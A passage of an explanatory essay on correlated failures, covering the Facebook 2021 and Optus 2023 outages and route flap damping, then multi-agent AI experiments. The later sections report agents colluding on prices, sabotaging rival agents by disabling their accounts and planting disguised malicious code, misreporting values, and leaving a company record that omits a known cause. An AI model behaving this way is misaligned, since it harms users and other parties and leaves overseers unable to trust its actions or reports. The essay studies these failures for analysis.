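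Each name server then followed a rule to withdraw its BGP routes if it cannot reach the data centres, because the most likely cause is a fault in its own connection. ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021) infers that Facebook announced the same routes from many places, a technique called anycast. If a site in Madrid lost its link to the backbone and withdrew its routes, for example, routers in Spain would switch to the next site, such as one in Paris, and users would hardly notice.

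When the whole backbone went down, every site lost contact with the data centres. Each name server withdrew its routes, as it would have done if it alone had been cut off. The servers were still running, but nobody could reach them.

The apps would have failed even without this rule, since the small facilities could not fetch anything from the data centres. But the withdrawal disabled many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate, because those tools depended on DNS. It also overloaded other companies' DNS resolvers, the machines that look up names for users. Martinho and Strickx report in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that resolvers were handling 30 times the usual number of queries, because apps and people kept trying again after lookups failed.

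*Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* (Huston, 2021) explains why the failure spread to users so quickly. Resolvers cache an answer for a period set by the name's owner. If that period is a day or more, few users would notice a short interruption, but Facebook had chosen short periods. Once the cached answers expired, a resolver tried each of Facebook's name servers, got no reply and returned a general error. A user's device responds to that error by trying any other resolvers it is configured to use, which multiplies the queries.

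### Nearly six hours without a name

The missing routes were easy to see from outside Facebook. Martinho and Strickx, who worked at Cloudflare, found a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. By 15:58 the routes to Facebook's name servers were gone. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a fault in their own resolver. They could see what had happened to the routes, but they couldn't explain the cause because they had no view of Facebook's backbone.

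Facebook's engineers depended on the network they were trying to repair, as the ARPANET's control centre had in 1980. They could not reach their data centres over it, and the out-of-band network, a separate one for reaching equipment when the main one fails, was down too. ThousandEyes concluded that Facebook did not seem to have an out-of-band network. Facebook's report implies that it did, but does not explain why it failed.

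The company therefore sent people to the data centres. To keep intruders out, Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access. Huston quotes an employee who told NBC News, "Everyone is just sort of standing around." Facebook considered better security on ordinary days worth the slower recovery.

Restoring the backbone ended the original fault, but the engineers could not safely turn everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers brought the load back gradually, which they had practised in drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, though no drill had simulated losing the entire backbone. facebook.com began to resolve again at 21:20 UTC, about five and a half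 hours after it disappeared. Facebook says some 3 billion people use its services, a figure Huston treats as marketing.

The name servers were compliant in the narrow sense, but the audit tool was not.

### The maximum-prefix limit

Optus's routers disconnected because of a different protective rule, the maximum-prefix limit, which caps the number of prefixes a router will accept from a neighbour. Operators can set this limit to protect a router's limited memory if a mistake elsewhere sends it far more routes than it normally handles. Siddiqui writes in *Optus Outage Exposes Australia's Internet Resilience* that a router that exceeds the limit can issue a warning, but by default it closes the session. On all the major makes of router, the session then stays closed until somebody clears it by hand, unless the operator has set an optional timer to reopen it. The reopened session will close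 again if the neighbour is still sending too many routes.

This limit is a sensible precaution between two companies. If Sprint had set one on its session with MAI in 1997, the false routes would probably have gone no further, and only MAI would have lost its connection. The limit does more harm if the excess routes have already entered a network and are spreading among its own routers, because each router then counts the same routes and may cut itself off.

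### Ninety routers at Optus

At 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, all of Optus's internet, mobile and fixed-line services failed across Australia. *Optus Outage Origins (OOO, nasty)* (Worthington, 2023) reproduces the company's explanation to a Senate inquiry. While Optus's parent company, Singtel, was upgrading software at an internet exchange in North America, Optus received routing information from a different Singtel router. The routing changes passed through several layers of Optus's network and exceeded preset limits on about 90 provider-edge routers, which connect customers to the network's core. These routers then disconnected themselves. The limits were default settings from the manufacturer, Cisco.

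Optus did not use the term "maximum-prefix limit" in that passage, but iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* reports that Optus's equipment logs showed alerts about IPv6 prefixes exceeding a threshold, which fits Siddiqui's explanation well. A contributor to *Optus downtime chat + affecting SMS verification toTelstra?*, a discussion among Australian network operators, guessed that the routers had reached a default limit of 524,288 IPv6 routes, but did not know which model of router Optus used.

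The companies disagreed in public about the cause. Optus first pointed to routing changes that followed Singtel's upgrade, and Singtel replied that the upgrade was not the root cause. Optus then told the Senate that the upgrade was the trigger and that the root cause was in its own routers. The Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, part of the inquiry's report, also quotes Cisco's reply that its routers "performed as configured".

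Cisco's statement is probably correct, but an operator may never have considered a default setting. Optus's chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, testified that her team did not know about the failsafe and had not identified the risk that all 90 routers would shut themselves down at once. The routers behaved as configured, although apparently nobody at Optus had decided that they should. The network had several levels of backup, but it lost all of them when the routers disconnected.

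Optus had 150 engineers and technicians working on the problem, supported by another 250 staff and five suppliers. For about six hours they investigated six possible causes, including an attack, a fault in network authentication and Optus's own overnight maintenance, which they reversed without effect. They eventually found the right lead in the alerts about IPv6 prefixes, and at 10:21 a.m. they found that resetting the routing connections restored service. They then reset about 100 devices at 14 sites, some of them in person, and let traffic back gradually to avoid a surge. By 4 p.m., 12 hours after the outage began, service was back for 99% of customers.

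Like Facebook, Optus had rehearsed for a smaller disaster. According to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*, Optus's exercise covered the loss of one state, Western Australia, and a possible attack on an exchange in South Australia, but not the loss of the whole network.

Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* records that Optus later changed its gateway routers, where routes enter from outside, so that they would not pass such large changes inward. This is a better place for the protection. If a gateway rejects the excess routes, Optus may lose one of its external connections, but the routers behind the gateway never receive those routes, so the routes can't cause them to disconnect.

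### Emergency calls and the towers that stayed on

The outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers and 400,000 small businesses. Melbourne's trains stopped for an hour because drivers could not talk to the control centre, and phone services failed at 70 hospitals and clinics belonging to one company. Optus first told the Senate that 228 calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, had failed, then soon corrected the number to 229. In January 2024 it raised the figure to at least 2,697. An employee had searched the records with a wrong parameter, so Optus had checked on the welfare of only 229 callers.

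Those calls should have gone through on another company's network, because a mobile phone that loses its own network can make an emergency call on a competitor's. The rival carrier Telstra said the emergency service itself operated normally throughout. Optus's 4G and 5G towers shut down when they lost their connection to the core network, as they should have. But some 3G equipment stayed on the air although it could not carry calls, and some phones within range of it apparently stayed with Optus and did not look for another network. Optus gave this explanation to an official review led by Richard Bean, a former telecommunications regulator, and the review's expert advice supported it.

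The 3G equipment needed the same rule that Facebook's name servers had followed, which was to withdraw if they could not reach the core. That rule would have been right for Optus's towers even if all of them were cut off at once, because phones could have used Telstra's network instead, whereas Facebook's users had no other way to reach Facebook. Whether all the components can safely withdraw therefore depends on whether something outside the group can still provide the service.

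According to the Australian Government, the Bean review dealt with emergency calls, communication with customers and the handling of complaints. It examined the routers' failure in less depth, so the public explanation of why 90 routers disconnected comes mostly from Optus's own evidence. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, including testing the emergency system from end to end every six months and requiring operators to be able to reach their management tools remotely when the core network is down. Facebook's engineers also could not reach their tools remotely during the 2021 outage.

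These measures did not end the failures at Optus. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports that hundreds of emergency calls failed on 18 September 2025 and that two deaths were related to them. An independent review found that Optus and its contractor Nokia made at least ten mistakes during a network upgrade, so human error explains much more of that incident than of the 2023 outage.

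### Route flap damping

Some protective rules misfire because they count one event several times. Route flap damping, which made recovery harder after the AS 7007 leak, is a well-studied example. Each change to a route, called a flap, makes routers across the internet do extra work. In *BGP Route Flap Damping*, Villamizar (1998) aimed to reduce that work without slowing recovery for generally stable routes.

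Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, explain how it works. A router keeps a penalty score for each prefix from each neighbour. Every change to the route adds a fixed amount, and the score decays over time. If the score is p(t) at time t, then at a later time t′, with no further changes, it is

p(t′) = p(t) · e^(−λ(t′ − t))

The operator sets λ, usually by choosing a half-life, the time in which the score falls by half. If the score rises above a suppression threshold, the router stops using the route. It uses the route again once the score falls below a lower reuse threshold. The default settings in 2002 were:

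| Setting | Cisco | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a withdrawal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalty for announcing the route again | 0 | 1,000 |
| Penalty for a change of path or other attribute | 500 | 500 |
| Suppression threshold | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Reuse threshold | 750 | 750 |
| Half-life | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest suppression | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

If a neighbour withdraws a route three times, two minutes apart, a Cisco router with these defaults gives the route a score of about 2,740, because the first two penalties have decayed a little by the time of the third. As the designers intended, the router does not use the route until the score falls to 750, which takes 28 minutes.

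Mao and colleagues showed that a single withdrawal can produce the same result. In their example, networks 1 to 5 all connect to each other, and a further network, X, connects only to network 5. Network 1 holds the destination. When it withdraws its route, the others do not immediately give up. Each still has routes that it learned from its neighbours, and it tries those, although none of them works any longer. Routers normally wait 30 seconds between announcements about the same route, so the news spreads unevenly. X receives four messages from network 5:

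| Message | Why network 5 sends it | Penalty at X with Cisco's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| New path 5-2-1 | It has lost its direct route and tries network 2's | 500 |
| New path 5-2-3-1 | Network 2 has lost its direct route and is trying network 3's | 500 |
| New path 5-3-4-2-1 | That path has failed too, and a longer one remains | 500 |
| Withdrawal | No paths remain | 1,000 |

After decay, the total is slightly under 2,500, which is above Cisco's threshold, so X does not use network 1's route when it is announced again. With Juniper's defaults, the new announcement adds 1,000, which brings the score to almost 3,500, above the threshold of 3,000. X has no other way to reach the destination, so one brief interruption cuts it off for at least 15 minutes. With the settings that European operators recommended at the time, some prefixes could be out of use for an hour.

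Mao and colleagues confirmed the effect on real Cisco and Juniper routers in a smaller test network. They also found that changes of the kind that can cause it were frequent in records of live routing. Each of the four messages counts toward the penalty as a separate sign of instability, although all four come from one withdrawal. As a safeguard, the recommended settings kept routers from suppressing a route before its fourth flap, but in this example one withdrawal produces four. Mao and colleagues suspected that most providers used their manufacturer's defaults, in which case many routers receiving similar messages would suppress the same good route.

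*Route Flap Damping* (2002), a message to the routing group of RIPE, the European operators' forum, thanked the researchers for the finding and noted that the group's own recommendations had described the problem less clearly since 1998. In a talk to RIPE that year, Mao advised a higher suppression threshold and gentler treatment of routes with no alternative. By the early 2010s, most operators had turned damping off entirely because it penalised well-connected sites, whose withdrawals generate more messages. Later measurements indicated that, with a few constants changed, damping could still suppress persistently unstable routes while leaving well-behaved ones alone.

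### The arithmetic of correlated action

Engineers often add spare components on the assumption that they will fail independently. Suppose each of 90 routers has a 1% chance of disconnecting itself in a given year (an invented figure, since Optus has published no such rate). If the failures are independent, the chance that all 90 disconnect is 0.01⁹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is effectively zero. But if all 90 routers share one threshold and receive the same routes, either all of them exceed it or none does, so the chance that all 90 disconnect is 1%.

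| | Independent failures | One shared threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of routers that disconnect | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that none disconnects | 40% | 99% |
| Chance that exactly one disconnects | 37% | 0 |
| Chance that all 90 disconnect | 10⁻¹⁸⁰ | 1% |

The average failure rate is the same whether routers fail independently or share a threshold, so measuring how often a typical router fails cannot distinguish the two cases. If failures are independent, the operator loses at least one router in most years and learns how the limit behaves. A shared threshold causes no trouble in 99 years out of 100, which makes the network look more reliable than it is.

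Real systems fall between these extremes, but even a slight chance of a shared failure dominates the result. Let c be the probability of an event that disconnects every router, and let q be the probability that any one router fails independently in a year without such an event. The chance of losing all n routers is

P(all) = c + (1 − c) · qⁿ

If c is one in 10,000 and q is 1%, then P(all) for 90 routers is almost exactly one in 10,000, and using 900 routers would not improve it. The only way to reduce it meaningfully is to lower c, for example by stopping the excess routes at the gateway. Giving the routers different limits would help somewhat, because a moderate surge would then disconnect only some of them, but a surge above the highest limit would still disconnect them all. The formula applies to any group whose members can fail for a shared reason, including AI agents that run on the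 same language model and tend to make the same choice.

### Safe for one, unsafe for all

These rules are hard to design because the right action depends on facts a component may not have. A name server that has lost contact with the data centres should withdraw if other sites are working and should probably stay if none are, but its failed connection looks the same in both cases.

One remedy would be for each name server to check whether other sites are still announcing their routes and to withdraw only if some are. This could still fail if the servers act at the same moment, because each would find the others still announcing and withdraw. The same kind of simultaneous move keeps two networks in the DISAGREE example switching back and forth. Random delays would make a simultaneous withdrawal less likely, because servers that checked later would find that others had already withdrawn.

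Facebook could also have let its name servers keep answering whenever their checks were inconclusive. A site that was the only one cut off would then have kept attracting users it could not serve, so the company would have had more small failures but a less severe large one. At Optus, a timer that reopened closed sessions might have shortened the outage, but 90 routers with the same timer would have reconnected together and, if the excess routes were still there, disconnected together again.

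## Experiments with AI agents that make the same reasonable choice

The routers at Optus disconnected together because they shared a threshold. AI agents that run on the same language model have much more in common. Researchers have begun to test what happens when a group of these agents faces the same situation. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the widest range of such tests.

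An experiment resembles the routing incidents if every agent was compliant and one agent working alone would have done no harm. Compliance is harder to judge for an agent than for a router, because a router's settings determine exactly what it does, while an agent's instructions usually state a goal without specifying the method. It seems fair to call an agent compliant if it pursued its assigned goal by means its instructions allowed.

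### A queue that hardly anyone got through

Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up background programs that submitted their jobs to the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent has good reason to send requests often, because a place may open at any moment and a rival may take it. When every agent does this, the requests use up the bandwidth. In 2021, apps and resolvers that kept looking up facebook.com overloaded other companies' machines in much the same way. The agents broke no instruction that Anthropic mentions, though most engineers would consider 30 requests a second inconsiderate on a shared system. Anthropic reports no run with a single agent, which would have had no rivals to beat. It also doesn't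 give the number of agents or say how typical this run was, so the figures are better evidence of how bad the congestion can get than of how often it happens.

In Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a study from March, the rules of a similar competition are fully specified. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, and in each round every agent requests between 2 and 8 units. If the requests add up to 20 or less, everyone gets what they asked for. If the total X is higher, an agent that asked for x units receives only

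x · (20 / X)²

If all five ask for 4 units, they each get 4. If they all ask for 8, then X is 40 and each gets 8 · (1/2)² = 2 units, no more than if they had all asked for the minimum. Yet asking for more always pays for the individual:

| The other four each ask for | A fifth agent that asks for 4 gets | A fifth agent that asks for 8 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The same is true whatever the other four agents request. If they ask for S units in total and the fifth agent asks for x, the fifth agent receives 400x / (S + x)² on an overloaded server, which rises with x as long as x is smaller than S. S is always at least 8, so the fifth agent does best by asking for the maximum.

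Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the agents' goals. One put the agent's own work first, one put avoiding overload first, and one did not rank the two. The agents could see after each round how much they had lost, yet they overloaded the server under all three wordings, though less under the second and third. An agent that asked for too much was following its instructions under the first wording, but one that kept asking for a lot under the second was arguably disobeying. No agent could have overloaded the server alone, since each could request at most 8 of the server's 20 units. The experiment is small, with three repetitions of five rounds for each wording, and the penalty is harsher than on many real servers, which would still deliver their full capacity when overloaded.

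### Eighteen agents and one branch name

In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game, Anthropic simultaneously started 30 agents based on the same model. Eighteen of them created a branch (a named line of work in a shared store of code) called "mvp-game-loop".

This is the closest of Anthropic's results to the routing incidents. The branch name was sensible, no instruction ruled it out, and it would have caused no trouble if only one agent had chosen it. The harm was slight because agents can rename a branch. Timing probably mattered too, since if the agents had started one after another, the later ones could have seen that the name was taken.

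Anthropic found the same uniformity in other settings. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, but all do worse if everyone betrays than if everyone cooperates. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

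Agents that could talk to each other still sometimes made the same choice. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have discussed their plans. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Another group, of 45 agents with identical prompts and a shared forum, divided up the work well when searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. One possible reason is that a separate agent accepted only new flaws, so agents got no credit for copying each other's work.

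In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) measured what identical agents do when they must act at the same time. The test was the dining philosophers problem, a classic in computer science. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at the same moment, they deadlock, and nobody can eat until somebody puts a fork down.

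When five copies of the same model acted simultaneously, the share of runs that deadlocked ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that chose its moves at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs. Four of the five models did clearly worse than the random program, while GPT-5.2's result was too close to the program's to distinguish them. When the agents took turns, three of the five models never deadlocked. The other two, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, sometimes failed because agents kept waiting until time ran out, which also counted as a deadlock.

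Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one condition at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the worst result:

| Condition | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Five agents acting at once, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Instruction to vary the timing of moves | 0% |
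| Rule that half the agents reach left first and half right | 0% |
| Ten agents, no messages | 10% |

Simultaneous moves cause the same problem here as in the DISAGREE example from routing. The agents followed their instructions, which specified their goal but gave them no way to avoid making the same move. A single round of messages was not enough to prevent this, presumably because the agents announced their plans at the same time and had no chance to revise them.

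Ten agents deadlocked less reliably than five, so uniformity cannot fully explain the deadlocks. If every agent always made the same move, groups of both sizes would deadlock equally reliably. All five models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Matching prices without a private channel

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. Each agent sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and had the goal of maximising its own profit. In such games, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards cost.

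When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they used it to collude. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Even after Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

The version without a communication channel is more relevant here because matching a competitor's publicly posted price is ordinary business. Human sellers who privately agree on minimum prices are usually breaking the law, so the agents that did so through the channel violated a norm even if their prompts did not mention it. The appropriate comparison for the group is with sellers who undercut each other. Comparing it with a single agent helps little, since a seller with no competitors would also charge a high price.

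In Huang and colleagues' pricing game, collusion was less consistent. Three sellers with a cost of 10 posted prices for ten rounds and could send each other public messages. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised the agents to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance.

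Price matching also differs from the routing incidents because sellers gain by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense, whereas nobody gained from the AS 7007 leak or the Optus outage. Uniform behavior like that of routers may partly explain the high prices, but the agents were also pursuing profit, a goal routers don't have.

### Facts that did not reach the decision

In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these private facts made the other option clearly better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

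Groups of Mythos 5 agents, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups using the other models were right in only 17–36% of runs, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

No agent in this experiment had to lie or disobey for the group to fail. Each could reasonably take the agreement of three others as evidence, although the agreement came from facts they all shared. The comparison with a single agent is not quite equal, because that agent received all the facts at once instead of having to collect them from others. The experiment therefore shows that groups lose information that one well-informed agent would use, but not that a group does worse than one of its own members, who would have known only part of the facts. Anthropic notes that human groups make the same mistake in studies of this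 design.

Telling agents to trust each other more might not help, because in a companion experiment agents trusted too readily. In that experiment, an agent relied on four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Newer models did better in both experiments, but an instruction that simply raised or lowered trust would improve one result and worsen the other.

Huang and colleagues found that a single sentence about trust could decide whether five AI agents, working in turn, reached the right treatment plan for a medical case. The second agent correctly recommended the treatment in the guidelines. The third, instructed to act as a biased senior doctor, recommended the wrong one. When the prompts for the last two agents described this doctor as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, even though the prompts warned that authorities can be mistaken. Without the description,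 it was right in all ten. The last two agents resemble the networks that accepted Verizon's false routes in 2019. However, the researchers planted the error, so the experiment shows how a mistake can spread, but not how likely one is to arise.

### Roles that narrow the account

Rohit Krishnan tested whether truthful agents could together produce a false record, and described the results in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*. He simulated a service company with tickets, email, chat and billing records, and gave five agents the roles of operations lead, finance controller, customer-success lead, engineering lead and compliance officer. The company then had to deal with an outage at an important customer, a medical firm. The cause involved a decision to hold an approval, and the evidence arrived over several rounds:

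1. The finance agent wrote a line about "release timing" that left out the decision to hold the approval.
2. The engineering agent read that line and wrote about the order of releases, with no trace of the decision.
3. The operations agent read engineering's line and changed the work order to "monitoring".
4. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened. They wrote five more reports but did not correct the record.

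By the sixth round, the company's records all contained the same account, which omitted the cause. The billing system also showed that the outage clock had stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and a review. Pressure from the company's leadership did not change the result. When Krishnan gave the same scenario to a single agent, its account did not drift.

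Each summary was reasonable for the role of the agent that wrote it, and the errors built up as the agents relied on one another. But the agents were not fully compliant, because they left an official record that their own written reasons contradicted. Krishnan says a human manager who did this would be guilty of misconduct. The single agent also had an advantage because it could presumably see all of the company's systems, while each of the five could see only part of them.

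Krishnan acknowledges that the effect was hard to produce. In several earlier scenarios the agents stayed truthful, for example when the temptation to lie was too obvious, when the raw evidence appeared early, or when every role could see the same lasting document. His result is good evidence that such drift is possible, but not of how common it is. The earlier scenarios also suggest that ordinary features of a workplace, such as a shared document, may be enough to prevent it.

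Huang and colleagues report a sharper contrast between one agent and several. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city that shares its name with others. Working alone, the model always asked what the user meant. In a chain where one agent interpreted the request and others made bookings or placed trades, it never asked. One chain picked a Springfield without checking which one the user meant, and another turned an unspecified trade into an order to buy. The researchers had not told any agent to ask questions or to avoid them, so the agents were following their instructions. But each agent responded only once, and the first agent in the trading chain sent its output to the next agents, so a question from it would not have reached the user. The design of the chain may have mattered as much as the agents' behaviour. The researchers also ran each case only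 three times.

The same study also tested a chain of three agents that turned a technical report into an advertisement. Only the first agent saw the report. A language model scored the final text for distortion from 1 (accurate) to 10 (invented), and the average scores for five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. Of 61 distortions, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, and only two were outright inventions. The study did not compare the chain with a single agent, which might also have exaggerated when asked to write an advertisement.

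### Sabotage under contradictory instructions

Anthropic's most dramatic experiment is weaker evidence about components that follow their rules. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and at first they had no information about one another. As in BAD GADGET, the three could not all achieve their goals.

A router in that position only keeps changing its route, but the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and attacked. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Opus 4.8 gave one such program a name that made it look like a harmless system monitor.

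Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that every agent accepted. That figure includes some runs in which agents locked the others out before undoing this and making peace. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up what their own users had asked for.

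The harm depended on the group, because a single agent given one of these tasks would have had no other agent to fight. But no user had asked for sabotage, and inspecting any single agent's actions would have revealed it. The contradictory instructions triggered the conflict, which became destructive because individual agents misbehaved. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

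The same objection applies to Huang and colleagues' experiment with two exploring drones. In all eight runs, the drone that passed information to the other misreported the value of locations, apparently to keep better ones for itself.

### Groups that are less alike

Most of these experiments used copies of one model with nearly identical instructions. Anthropic cautions that agents outside these experiments will probably act "in higher variance ways than we see here", because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. That is plausible, given how many agents chose the same branch name, but Anthropic did not test people on the same tasks.

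Giving agents different owners does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated several users who shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. This comparison is more direct than Krishnan's or Anthropic's, and the tasks are closer to everyday use. But the causes were mixed. Some teams stalled as they grew, which could happen without misconduct, while some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

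Programming tasks show a similar loss. In *CooperBench*, a benchmark built from real open-source projects, agents succeeded 30% less often on average when working together than when working individually. This was partly because their messages were vague or badly timed, and partly because they did not do what they had told each other they would.

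## What the cases share and how AI agents differ from routers

Groups of routers and groups of AI agents fail for some of the same reasons, which the table makes easier to see. The policy conflicts in it are mostly worked examples, although one form has occurred in practice inside single networks. The last two rows are experiments, and the "rule" listed for each is a goal, because the agents chose their own methods.

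| Case | Trigger | Rule obeyed | What spread or multiplied the harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1980 | Dropped bits left three versions of one update | Accept and pass on any later update | Each version counted as later than another | A patch to ignore one node's updates |
| AS 7007, 1997 | A router announced pieces of other networks' routes as its own | Prefer the more specific route and keep it until withdrawn | Loose filtering, lost withdrawals, session resets | MAI unplugged its equipment, and the routes died out over hours |
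| Optimiser leak, 2019 | A customer passed on invented routes | Prefer the more specific route | Verizon and networks beyond it accepted the routes | A telephone call to DQE |
| Miami leak, 2026 | Automation deleted a condition from an export policy | Announce every route that matches the policy | A large provider passed the routes on | An operator restored the settings |
| Policy conflicts | None, or a brief link failure | Use the highest-ranked route | Each change altered the neighbours' choices | A new policy or deliberate session resets |
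| Session resets, 2010 | A valid but unusual attribute | Close the session on a malformed update | Faulty routers corrupted the attribute | The scheduled end of the test |
| Session resets, 2025 | A corrupt attribute | Forward unknown attributes; close the session on a malformed update | Some routers forwarded the message and others disconnected | Unknown |
| Facebook, 2021 | A command cut the backbone | Withdraw if the data centres are unreachable | Every site lost contact at once | Staff restored the backbone on site |
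| Optus, 2023 | A surge of routes | Disconnect above a preset limit | About 90 routers exceeded their limits together | Engineers reset about 100 devices |
| Amazon, 2025 | One worker fell far behind | Apply a plan that has passed its check; delete old plans | Other services depended on the database | Engineers restored the records and held back incoming work |
| Agents' job queue | Limited bandwidth | Get your own jobs accepted | Agents sent requests 30 times a second | Nothing reported |
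| Agents' company record | One summary left out a decision | Report from your own role | Later reports relied on earlier ones | Nothing; the record stayed wrong |

In most of the cases in the table, the harm was far greater than the trigger's direct effect. The Facebook case is an exception, because the first command alone cut off every data centre.

### Four mechanisms

Most of the table comes down to four mechanisms:

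- **Trusted forwarding.** A component accepts what a neighbour sends, checks little more than its form, and passes it on. The three route leaks and the 2025 session resets spread this way, as did the omission in the company record.
- **Incompatible local preferences.** Each component ranks its options sensibly, but the rankings together allow no stable outcome, or allow a bad one to persist. BAD GADGET and the backup link that stayed in use are the routing examples. The agents that had to rewrite one program in different languages were in a similar position.
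- **Correlated action.** Many components do the same thing at once because they share a rule, a threshold or a model. Examples are Facebook's name servers, Optus's routers and the 18 agents that chose one branch name. The components need not exchange any messages, because each would have done the same alone.
- **Failed assumptions about time or order.** A rule is safe only if events happen quickly enough or in a certain sequence, and one day they don't. This happened on the ARPANET and at Amazon.

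Some cases involve more than one mechanism. Optus's routers acted together, but only after internal forwarding had carried the excess routes to all of them.

Other cases fit badly. The agents that jammed the job queue may have behaved alike because they shared a model, but a mixed group with the same incentives might have jammed it too. In 2010 the session rule disconnected machines that really were faulty. The four agents that voted for the worse job candidate simply never combined their facts. They forwarded nothing false and had no conflicting aims.

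A list drawn from a dozen known cases will naturally fit most of them, so a fairer test is to apply it to new ones. The SiliconANGLE article describes two more outages from 2025. At Cloudflare, a permissions change produced duplicate data, which pushed a configuration file over a size limit, and the company's proxy software rejected it. This looks like the Optus outage again. An input that presumably reached many machines exceeded a protective limit. At Microsoft's Azure Front Door, an automated system correctly blocked faulty data, but the clean-up then triggered a dormant bug in another component. The list adds little to the explanation here, because an unusual sequence of events exposed an ordinary defect.

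### Perrow and Leveson on prevention

Two theories of accidents in complex systems are relevant to these cases. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the older one after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It depends on two properties, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see or understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others.

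Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have prevented, which he called a normal accident. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012), he limits the term to cases where everyone tries hard to be safe and two or more failures still interact unexpectedly.

The term "normal accident" is hard to apply. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Perrow (2011) used the Fukushima nuclear disaster to illustrate what normal accidents lead to. A year later he wrote that Fukushima was not a normal accident, because the operating company had ignored warnings. CAIDA's 2003 talk on routing called a feared collapse from conflicting policies a "perfect 'normal accident'", but a normal accident requires at least two failures, and BAD GADGET requires none.

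The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues distinguish reliability from safety in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac et al., 2009). A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while safety is a property of the whole system. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander. Lowering the spacecraft's legs produced brief false signals, which the engineers knew to expect. As its specification required, the software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines. The lander crashed although every component had worked as specified.

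On this view, an accident happens when nothing enforces the constraints that keep the system safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Leveson and colleagues add that every controller, human or automatic, relies on a model of the system it controls, and that accidents often follow when the model is wrong. Facebook's name servers fit this description well, since their rule was based on the assumption that the fault was local.

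The two theories differ most over prevention. Perrow held that extra safety devices add complexity and so cause new accidents. He wanted systems divided into modules that fail separately, and he wanted society to abandon dangerous systems that could not be divided, such as existing nuclear plants. Leveson and colleagues agree with him about backup devices but argue that these are only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

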